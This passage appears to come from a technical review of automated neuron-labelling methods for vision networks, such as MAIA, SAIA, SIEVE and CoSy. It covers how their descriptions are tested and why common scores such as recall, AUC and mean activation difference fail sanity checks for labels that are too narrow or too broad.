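Other errors come from the language model. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA sometimes stops testing after it generates one picture that activates the unit more than any exemplar did. In one run, it settled on an overly specific label after a single underwater picture. They call this confirmation bias and say that MAIA needs human supervision. Their instructions may have contributed to the bias by telling MAIA to revise its hypotheses only if a picture activates the unit more than earlier ones did. This rule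 leaves out the best reason to revise a hypothesis, which is a picture that fits it but doesn't activate the unit.

The choice of language model matters too. When the team replaced GPT-4V with Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini responded to a test on a dog standing on grass by reporting an activation of 14.21 for a nonexistent picture of a cat lying on grass.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and MAIA lets users replace them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowdsourced comparison of labelling methods, ran MAIA with GPT-4o, which was cheaper and performed better. Describing 100 neurons still cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. At the ResNet-50 price, describing the 2,048 units in that network's last block would cost about $1,300, while CLIP-Dissect needs only minutes of computing. MAIA also failed to describe about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the transformer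 neurons on the first attempt.

### SAIA: testing the conclusion before stopping

MAIA decides when it has enough evidence. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a test that the agent must pass before it reaches a conclusion. The paper's system, SAIA, looks for attributes that affect how well a model recognises something, such as flowers in the case of a vase detector that relies on them. Its tools resemble MAIA's, and its language model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

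In one run, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. A second copy of the language model then wrote prompts for two sets of teddy bear pictures, only one of which had educational settings. An image generator drew the pictures and the model under study scored them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA gets the pictures and scores back and begins a new round of experiments. In this run, the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA refined its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds. If a run reaches ten rounds, SAIA returns the hypothesis that did best.

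Putting a teddy bear in both sets of pictures makes the test harder to pass. A teddy bear detector responds more strongly to any teddy bear than to a bus, so comparing teddy bears with unrelated pictures would support almost any claim about the setting.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models, each deliberately built to rely on some attribute. The models cover 18 kinds of attribute, including colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model joins an object detector to a second model that checks for the attribute. One bird detector, for example, gives its full score to birds on a beach and a lower score to birds elsewhere.

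To grade a description, the team generated ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, then counted how many scored as predicted. SAIA's results improved from round to round and approached those of the correct descriptions. They ended well above those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. They also beat the best of ten such agents, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

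However, SAIA should do well on this grade, because it has to pass almost the same test before it stops. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 compared two candidate descriptions with the correct one and chose the closer in meaning. Where the planted reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's description over each of three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage given that 50% would be a tie.

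Another ten models relied on two attributes each. Five needed both, such as a bench detector that responds fully only to wooden benches on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA found both attributes in one of them. The MAIA-style agent never found both.

Much of this difference comes from SAIA's test, which is good at catching descriptions that are too broad but can easily miss ones that are too narrow. Suppose SAIA concludes that a detector scores benches higher when they are wooden. If the detector gives high scores only to wooden benches on a beach, most of the wooden benches in the test will score low and the conclusion will fail. If either wood or a beach is enough for a high score, every wooden bench will score high, and the others will score low unless they happen to be on a beach. The conclusion will then pass even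 though it leaves out the beach.

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on widely used models. It reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The pedestrian finding could matter for safety, because people also cross where there is no crosswalk. The other two findings are harder to interpret. In many photographs the classroom is the only visible sign that someone is a teacher, so a model that didn't use it would have little other evidence. Li and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether a reliance is harmful.

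### Testing phrases from a list

Descriptions can be tested by experiment without an agent or even generated text. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes phrases from a fixed list and discards those that fail a test. Its method, SIEVE, first divides a neuron's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. SIEVE doesn't describe neurons with a low ratio, because they respond only a little more to the pictures that activate them most than to ordinary ones.

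For the remaining neurons, SIEVE crops the active regions of the top 20 pictures and groups similar crops, so a polysemantic neuron can have several descriptions. CLIP chooses two phrases per group from the list. Stable Diffusion then draws each phrase, and SIEVE measures how reliably the drawings activate the neuron. Ji and colleagues call this measure the activation rate. For one neuron, CLIP chose both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so the beards were probably a coincidence of the probing set.

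The results for ResNet-50 include a layer where nobody knows the right answers and the last layer, where the class names supply them:

| Method | Source of the description | Activation rate, second-to-last layer | Similarity to class names, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Generated | 46.1% | 0.309 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Generated | 51.5% | 0.437 |
| CLIP-Dissect | List of 3,000 words | 57.9% | 0.446 |
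| SIEVE | List of 3,000 words | 86.3% | 0.455 |

SIEVE's activation rate is about 1.5 times that of CLIP-Dissect with the same list, which supports the view that testing a phrase matters more than where it came from. But SIEVE discards phrases with low activation rates, so a high average is expected. In the last layer, which offers an independent check, SIEVE's lead almost disappears, and CLIP-Dissect does slightly better when the list is Broden's labels. The verification step removes phrases that fail to activate the neuron, but on this evidence it doesn't bring the remaining ones much closer to the correct description.

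### GH-ESD: testing explanations of failures

An object detector can find one bicycle in a photograph and miss another, so a description of its failures has to refer to individual objects. It may also have to describe how objects relate, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a car. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from researchers at Apple, generates such descriptions and then checks them against the detector's errors.

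The hypotheses come from two sources. First, a language model reads a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". Second, a vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the images, and the language model identifies the attributes that recur in these captions and the values they take. For example, a person or a car may hide an object. The language model then turns combinations of these values into further hypotheses.

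A vision-language model then looks at each object, marked with a box, and answers whether the hypothesis is true of it. GH-ESD uses the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, to calculate a match between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Domino's developers required an accuracy gap between a slice and the remaining images. Zhang and colleagues instead ask whether errors become more common as the match score rises. They think this guards against false matches, which shouldn't produce a steady rise in errors. GH-ESD sorts the objects with a match score above 0.5, slides a window along them and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the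 score.

This rule looks too easy to satisfy when windows are small, and Zhang and colleagues mention five objects as a possible minimum. Take five objects with matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. If the detector misses only the last one, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The rule could also overlook a real failure. If the vision-language model gives the same match to every picture taken at night, errors can't rise with the match, even if the detector misses half the bicycles. Zhang and colleagues report that the results are stable across a wide range of settings. They also offer a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between match and error and a p-value below 0.05.

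GESD, the benchmark built to test the method, uses about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. It includes the errors of four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Three experienced researchers studied these errors and defined 21 failure slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each slice.

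On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods. The comparison was fairer because the team gave two of the earlier methods a newer language model, GPT-5.2, in place of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o they originally used. GH-ESD also handles segmentation, and Zhang and colleagues report that the slices it found helped them improve an object detector.

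The benchmark makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The team replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so the only errors left were ones that experts had already described. In a real system, these errors would be mixed with others that have no obvious description.

### When similar models propose and judge

Most of these tests score a description using measurements of the network under study. A language model can't change how strongly a unit responds to a given picture, which gives experiments an advantage over asking another model whether a description sounds right. But language models still select the pictures the network is tested on, and image generators determine what those pictures look like.

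Suppose an agent describes the grass unit as "cattle grazing in a sunlit meadow". The generator produces images of cows on sunny grass, and the unit responds. The language model also prompts for unrelated pictures as a comparison. In the MAIA paper, the examples for a unit that detects masks are a red bus and a field of flowers. The grass unit doesn't respond to either, so the description passes the test. A horse on wet grass would show that neither cattle nor sunshine is necessary, but the language model has to generate that hypothesis before it prompts for the picture. A second copy of the same model is likely to miss the same possibilities.

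The image generator can also hide mistakes, as it did with LINE's label "longhorned vehicle" for the antelope unit. Testing descriptions on held-out real images avoids the need for a generator. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) has a model describe a feature from up to five exemplars. A model then judges which examples in a new set of activating and random ones match the description. If the describer mistakes a grid pattern for windows, a similar judge may make the same mistake on the new examples, and the wrong description will get a high score. Random examples are also easy to tell apart from activating ones, so "animals" could score well for a unit that responds only to dogs.

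SAIA's results give some direct evidence of a blind spot. Some of the 130 models had reliances that reverse a common association, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. SAIA did worse on these than on models with the usual association, although it still improved with each round. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations probably limited the hypotheses it proposed. Men in aprons are still easy to imagine and describe, and the model would be much less likely to propose a watermark or a slight difference between two X-ray machines.

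GH-ESD is meant to reduce this problem by drawing hypotheses from the images too. But its captions cover attributes that the language model selected beforehand, a restriction Zhang and colleagues added to keep the captions from varying too much. The captions may therefore never mention an attribute that the language model left out. Unlike a concept list, an agent's log shows only what the agent tried in that run. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a problem may exist even if MAIA finds no sign of it.

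They also suggest that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them, because a better image generator improved its descriptions. Their comparison of MAIA with eight expert researchers is evidence against this. The researchers had the same functions and instructions, yet people predicted the units' behaviour better from the researchers' descriptions than from MAIA's on all three networks. The difference must come largely from which hypotheses the researchers thought of and how they interpreted the results. Newer language models may do better at both, but a better image generator alone would not close the gap.

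## The case that fluent descriptions hide errors

Sceptics think generated descriptions can be worse than crude labels because their mistakes are harder to see. When Network Dissection labels a unit "crosswalk" and its exemplars show horizontal lines, most readers will suspect a mistake. A generated description such as "cattle grazing in a sunlit meadow" sounds as if someone had studied the unit, so readers may believe it whether or not it predicts what the unit does.

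Sceptics argue that many of the scores commonly used to check descriptions are almost the same for a correct description as for one that is too narrow or too broad. The main evidence comes from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's 2025 paper *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Oikarinen and Weng had used some of these scores in their earlier work.

### Five ways to be wrong

| Error | What activates the unit | Wrong description | Why it is wrong |
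|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Cats of any colour | "black cat" | White cats activate the unit too |
| Too broad | Dogs | "animals" | Horses and birds leave it inactive |
| True of the exemplars only | Sharks | "the sea" | The exemplars all show the sea, but an empty sea leaves the unit inactive |
| True of the image, but not what the unit uses | Stripes | "cat" | The cats in the probing set happen to be striped |
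| Invented by the describer | Dogs | "a dog waiting for its owner" | No picture shows that the dog is waiting for anyone |

Oikarinen and colleagues think most real mistakes are descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. For a unit that responds to sharks, "the sea" is too broad because it covers many pictures without sharks. A label is too narrow if it names only one of the things a polysemantic unit responds to.

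Exemplars can mislead even when they look convincing. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. In that study, neurons that seemed easy to interpret from their exemplars in one dataset appeared to do something completely different in another.

Other pictures in the probing set would show that "the sea" is wrong, but they can't show that "cat" is wrong if every cat in the set has stripes and nothing else does. Masking part of the picture may not help either. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which describes the evidence behind a classifier's decisions, includes a test that masks the region a phrase refers to and measures the change in the class probability. The paper warns that "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover many of the same pixels, so masking may not show which of them the classifier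 used.

A description can pass a test of usefulness even if part of it is made up. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied systems in which one model describes another model's activations in words and a third model reconstructs the activations from the text. Under the standard training method, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more and more unsupported details.

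### The pets unit

Oikarinen and colleagues show how scores can miss such errors with the pets unit, which is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Let $A$ be the set of pictures that activate the unit and $C$ the set that fit the description. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|}\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

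Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit. Papers that treat the unit as a classifier for the concept swap the two names. IoU is the overlap score from Network Dissection, computed here over whole pictures instead of pixels.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
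| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't separate the right description from one that is too broad. Precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. It also has the highest correlation, though correlation is undefined for "animal" because that label fits every picture.

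Recall matters because people measure it when they judge whether a label fits a unit's exemplars. They never see the pictures that leave the unit inactive, so they can't tell whether the label fits those too. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the human ratings of labels from Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect measure recall in this way. "Depictions", the label that Bai's team gave to 103 units as a baseline, would have a recall of 1 for every unit in every network.

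Researchers measure recall largely because it takes less work. Fifteen exemplars per unit are enough, whereas measuring precision or correlation also requires judgements on ordinary pictures, most of which don't contain the concept. When Oikarinen and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no human study that used a score without this kind of bias.

### Two sanity tests

To check other scores for the same weakness, Oikarinen and colleagues start with the right description of a unit and add errors to its concept vector, the list of ones and zeros that records which pictures fit the description. The missing-labels test changes a random half of the ones to zeros, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random zeros to ones until the number of ones doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

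Suppose a probing set has 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show dogs, and a unit has an activation of 1 on the dogs and 0 on everything else. The right description is "dog". The results would be:

| Score | Right description | Half the labels removed | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
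| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

AUC here is INVERT's score for how well the unit ranks pictures with the concept above the rest. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on pictures that fit the description minus its average on the rest. Removing half the labels hardly changes either score. The 50 dog pictures that lose their labels join 9,900 pictures without dogs and raise that group's average activation only from 0 to 0.005.

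The problem arises because the concept is rare. If half of all the pictures showed dogs, removing half the labels would lower the AUC to 0.83. But units often respond to rare things, and sparse autoencoder features are designed to be active rarely.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on eight groups of units from vision and language models, using each unit's class name or best-matching label as the right description. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also simulated ideal units, active on anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90% of cases in both tests, for real and simulated units alike. Of 18 scores, five passed, eleven failed and two gave mixed results. The table shows how often some of them fell for real units:

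| Score | Used for | Labels missing | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Linear Explanations | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | – | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | – | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | Language-model neurons | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | Human ratings of exemplars | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | Tests on generated pictures | 46% | 100% | Fail |
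| AUC, with the unit as a detector of the concept | INVERT, CoSy | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| AUC, with the description as a predictor of the unit | Human comparisons | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | CoSy, MAIA | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | Language-model neurons | 88% | 60% | Fail |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is drawn by varying the threshold for counting a picture as a match. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect choose their labels with different versions of the same formula. It is one of the two with mixed results, passing with some settings and failing with others.

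Correlation passes when the sample represents the whole dataset, but not when the sample is half strongest activations and half random inputs, a common shortcut with language models. Oversampling the strongest activations makes the score behave more like recall. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this is why Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations of language-model neurons could score very high on such samples and still have a low F1.

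### How far the tests can be trusted

Randomly deleting labels differs from writing a description that is too narrow, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real categories. They replaced the right label with its largest subcategory or its smallest broader category. Some percentages changed considerably, but the five scores still passed, and the scores in the table that had failed before failed again.

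The averages hide some differences between groups of units. On photographs of birds, where each concept appeared in at least 5% of the pictures, INVERT's form of AUC fell for every unit in both tests. IoU and F1 passed overall, but they fell for only 57% of a scene classifier's output units when half the labels were missing. Correlation was more consistent, falling for at least 97% of units in every group.

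Another experiment measured how well each score picks out the right description of units whose concept is known. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the right pairs ranked above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. They first used the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet classifier with their class names, and then added 400 broader categories with units to match:

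| Score | Class names only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| IoU and F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

All four scores look excellent when the candidates are class names, because the classes don't overlap and a wrong name is usually wrong for nearly every picture. When some candidates include others, as "dog" includes "beagle", recall and the mean difference become almost useless.

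This matters especially for generated descriptions. A language model can call the same unit "beagle", "dog", "pet" or "a dog on a sofa", so it has many ways to be slightly too narrow or too broad. Developers often test labelling methods on output units with class names, where such mistakes are impossible or easy to detect. Labels chosen from a long list of common words can also be too broad or too narrow, but each extra adjective or phrase in a generated description is another chance for error.

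Across ten such experiments, correlation did best with an average of 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87 and AUPRC with 0.84. Cosine similarity has a flaw that the sanity tests don't detect. Adding 1 to every activation adds no information about a unit, but in one experiment it made cosine similarity nearly useless, because units with a high average activation then matched labels that fit almost everything. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first. Most of these experiments used output units, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ systematically from them.

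They also present the two tests as a minimum requirement. A score that fails is unreliable on its own, and one that passes may still have other faults. For example, a high score doesn't show that training produced the concept described. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features were often surprisingly similar whether the features came from trained language models or from models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so features with good descriptions may reflect patterns in the input data. A similar comparison would be needed to tell whether the same is true of vision models.

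### How CoSy scores a description

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, is a benchmark for comparing descriptions from different methods. People have labelled few pictures with phrases as specific as "splashes of water", so CoSy makes its own pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that LINE tests its proposals in a similar way.

An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, first draws a set of pictures from the description, typically 50. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of photographs, such as ImageNet's validation images, and CoSy records the unit's average activation on each. Finally, CoSy compares the two sets of activations. Its AUC is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph. Its mean activation difference divides the gap between the two averages by the spread of the control activations:

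$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}}-\bar a_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

If the generated pictures have a mean activation of 5, and the control photographs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the score is 2. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values have little effect on it. The mean difference also reflects how strongly the pictures activate the unit.

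CoSy tested whether generated pictures are a fair substitute for photographs. It compared two generators and five prompts, using CLIP to measure how closely the results resembled real photographs, and the most detailed prompt generally gave the best match. It then ran generated pictures and photographs through four ImageNet classifiers. Output units responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, but the two distributions of responses overlapped heavily.

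*CoSy* also tested its scores on output units with known class names. The right names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. The mean difference was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the right names and close to zero for random ones. This shows that CoSy can reject a label unrelated to the unit, such as "coffee mug" for a submarine unit, but not whether it can reject one that is close but wrong, such as "yellow submarine".

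Both of its scores fail the missing-labels test, which suggests that it often can't detect a label that is too narrow. For example, a unit might respond equally to all dogs and to nothing else. About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. An image generated from either "dog" or "golden retriever" would activate the unit more strongly than the 88% of control photographs without dogs and, on average, half of those with dogs, so both labels would get an AUC of 0.94. If golden retrievers happened to activate the unit slightly more than other breeds, "golden retriever" would score higher than "dog" despite being too narrow.

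Descriptions that are too broad do worse. If the generator drew a dog for one in five pictures of an "animal" and other animals for the rest, the AUC would drop to about 0.54, barely better than chance.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why tests with generated pictures usually rely on such scores. These tests count every control photograph as a picture without the concept, because they have no record of which ones happen to show it. In the dog example, ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs include 5,900 of dogs. With 50 generated dogs, the IoU of the correct label would be 50 / 5,950, or less than 0.01. AUC and the mean difference are sensible choices because unlabelled dogs hardly affect them, but for the same reason they can't show that a description leaves out most of what activates the unit.

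Other tests that only require a unit to respond to generated pictures of a phrase share this weakness, including LINE's mean activation, SIEVE's activation rate and the MAIA paper's comparison of matching pictures. These tests favour descriptions that are too narrow, unlike human ratings of exemplars, which favour ones that are too broad. An invented detail usually makes a description narrower. If a describer adds "sunlit" to a phrase about cattle, the generator draws sunlit cattle, the unit still responds, and the score does not fall.

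CoSy can also give an accurate description a low score. *CoSy* acknowledges that image generators have trouble with abstract phrases such as "white objects", so the pictures may not show what the description means. This affects methods that produce abstract phrases more than those that select concrete nouns from a list.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a separate model judge whether each control photograph fits the description, which would allow the use of a score that passes both tests. They also suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, then combining them into F1. Combining the two forms of AUC in the same way passed both tests in simulations. For hidden units of ResNet-50, however, the combined score fell for 89% of units when labels were missing, just short of the 90% mark.

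### Labelling as learning in reverse

Even with better scores, a label that does well on one probing set may not do well on other images. In December 2025, Yan and colleagues argued that it can be guaranteed to do so under certain conditions, because labelling a unit is like training a classifier in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches a given concept, such as "dog", while labelling searches for a concept that matches a given part of a network. Both use a sample of images, so the theory of how well a trained classifier generalises also applies to labels.

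Their bound on the error of a score assumes a finite list of concepts and probing images drawn independently at random from the images that matter. It also limits how bad the chosen label can be. If $r$ is the largest likely error, $\hat c$ the chosen label and $c^*$ the best one on the list, then

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c)\ \ge\ \mathrm{sim}(f,c^*)-2r$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the true score for unit $f$. The factor of two covers the case in which the chosen label's score is too high by $r$ and the best label's score is too low by $r$. For accuracy, 10,000 images and a list of Broden's length, $r$ is 0.023, so the chosen label is at most 0.046 less accurate than the best one.

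The guarantee is weaker for other scores. For AUC, the error also depends on $\rho$, the share of images that show the concept:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}$$

$K$ is again the number of concepts, $N$ the number of images and $\delta$ the accepted risk that the bound fails. With the same images, the same list and 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.08 if the rarest concept on the list appears in 10% of images and 0.73 if it appears in 0.1%. The second figure is useless, since even a random label has an AUC of about 0.5. Reducing $r$ to 0.05 in the second case would take about 2.2 million images.

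Simulations by Yan and colleagues agree with this pattern. Estimates of AUC converged faster than estimates of IoU when the concept appeared in one image out of 20, but were much worse when it appeared in one out of 1,000. Estimates of accuracy needed the fewest images in both cases. With 1,000 candidate concepts, the gap between the chosen label and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, as the theory predicts.

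Accuracy has the best guarantee of the scores, but it is one of the least informative and fails both sanity tests. If a unit is active on 5% of images, the label "unicorn" is 95% accurate because it correctly predicts that the unit is inactive on all the others. The guarantee means that a score measured on the probing set is close to the true score, so "unicorn" would also be about 95% accurate on new images, but it would still be a bad label. The guarantee can't make the score meaningful or ensure that the best label on the list is a good one.

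Because of the assumption about sampling, the guarantee also doesn't cover some of the most worrying errors. If a label is based on one hospital's X-rays, the guarantee applies to more X-rays from that hospital but not to X-rays from elsewhere.

### Does the label change with the images?

A label that depends on which images happened to be in the probing set deserves little trust. In one example, CLIP-Dissect labelled the same unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on how many images it had. Yan and colleagues propose a procedure to measure this, which works with any labelling method:

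1. Draw a new probing set of the same size from the original one at random, allowing repeats, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on the new set and record the label.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, collect labels until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

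The result is a short list of plausible labels instead of a single answer. If "dog" wins 80 times, "puppy" 16 times and "fur" four times, the list is "dog" and "puppy". Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three networks:

| Network | Method | Runs won by the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79% | 2.1 |
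| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 28% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 54% | 5.6 |

Even with a fixed list, a different sample of the same images often changes the label. For ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect chose something other than its most frequent label in about a third of the runs. Network Dissection was more stable on two of the networks, perhaps because it uses the outlined regions, but far less stable on ConvNeXt-Base. CLIP-Dissect gave more abstract labels, such as "fostering", although it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed.

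Some of these changes may be harmless. A switch from "dog" to "puppy" matters less than one from "dog" to "signage", but both count as changes in the percentages. A stable label can also be wrong. If every cat in the original set has stripes, resampling will never produce one without them.

Yan and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the short list contains the right concept, assuming that this concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every rival's by some margin $\Delta$. With accuracy as the score, 10,000 images and a candidate list as long as Broden's, their bound on the chance that a single run picks the wrong label is 0.9% if $\Delta$ is 0.05, but 80% if $\Delta$ is 0.04. For a unit active on 5% of images, even a perfect label beats "unicorn" by only 0.05. With 100,000 images, a margin of 0.02 would be enough, but near-synonyms among the candidates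 may leave no margin.

The procedure is more convincing as a practical check than as a guarantee. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, most of the runs may be wrong in the same way. The exponents in the formula for the final probability also differ between the theorem and its proof, so the exact figure is uncertain.

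Checking descriptions with repeated runs adds little time for methods that use lists, because the network and CLIP process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs took about 30% longer than a single run. Generated descriptions would be harder to check, because the describer has to write a new one for every run. At the price reported for MAIA, 100 runs on 100 neurons of ResNet-50 would cost around $6,500. Someone would also have to decide whether "bow tie" and "formal neckwear" count as the same answer.

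## Do generated labels predict neuron activations better than listed ones?

Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out that ratings of exemplars measure only recall, and at the time they knew of no human study that had compared labelling methods with a sounder score. They then ran one. *Beyond Top Activations*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, compares methods by the correlation between a unit's activations and people's judgements of which pictures fit its label.

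The team first screened eight methods automatically, using SigLIP to judge the pictures, and then had people rate the labels from five. Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose labels from a list, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect generate text. Each method could use only one label per unit, so Linear Explanations could not use weighted sums and INVERT could not use logical formulas. The labels described 100 randomly chosen units from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

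### Choosing which pictures to rate

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label with 15 pictures and selected the pictures that showed the labeled concept. Having three people rate all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set would have cost about $600 for one label of one unit, or $600,000 for the whole study, so the team could afford only 180 pictures per label.

A random choice of 180 wouldn't work for rare concepts. If only 50 of the 50,000 pictures show the concept, there is an 84% chance that the sample contains none of them, and the correlation is then undefined. The team used importance sampling instead, which picks informative pictures more often and corrects for this afterwards. Correlation is an average, over all pictures, of the standardised activation $\bar a_i$ multiplied by the standardised concept value $\bar c_i$. The pictures that matter most are those for which this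 product is far from zero, so the ideal is to draw each picture with probability

$$q^*(x_i)\propto|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

The raters had yet to provide the concept values, so the team used SigLIP's estimates to guide the sampling. One fifth of the sampling probability remained uniform, so pictures with wrong estimates could still be selected. The correction then weights each rating in inverse proportion to how much the scheme favoured its picture. If a picture is 100 times likelier to appear than in a random sample, its rating counts one hundredth as much. SigLIP's errors therefore make the result noisier but don't bias it towards SigLIP's values. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this reduced the number of pictures needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13.

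### Combining unreliable votes

In a trial on units with known concepts, raters gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. A majority vote of three raters reduces this to 13% if they err independently, which is still too high for rare concepts. With 50 true examples among 50,000 pictures, majority voting would correctly mark about 43 and wrongly mark about 6,700 others.

The team therefore used Bayes' rule to turn the votes into a probability. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, each errs with probability $\eta$, and $\pi$ is the probability of the concept before any votes, then

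$$P(c=1\mid k)=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}+(1-\pi)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

The prior $\pi$, the starting probability that the concept is in the picture, makes a large difference. The team tried a flat prior of 5% for every picture and a prior equal to SigLIP's estimate for each picture. If two of three raters say yes, the flat prior gives a probability of 15%. With SigLIP's estimate as the prior, the same votes give 77% if the estimate is 50%, and 3% if it is 1%.

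Together, the two techniques reduced the cost about 40-fold. The study used 180 pictures and three raters for each of 1,000 labels and cost $2,160 in total.

### What the raters' answers showed

| Method | Source of the label | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | Both networks, SigLIP prior | Both networks, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | List | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
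| CLIP-Dissect | List | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | List | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | Generated | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Generated | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

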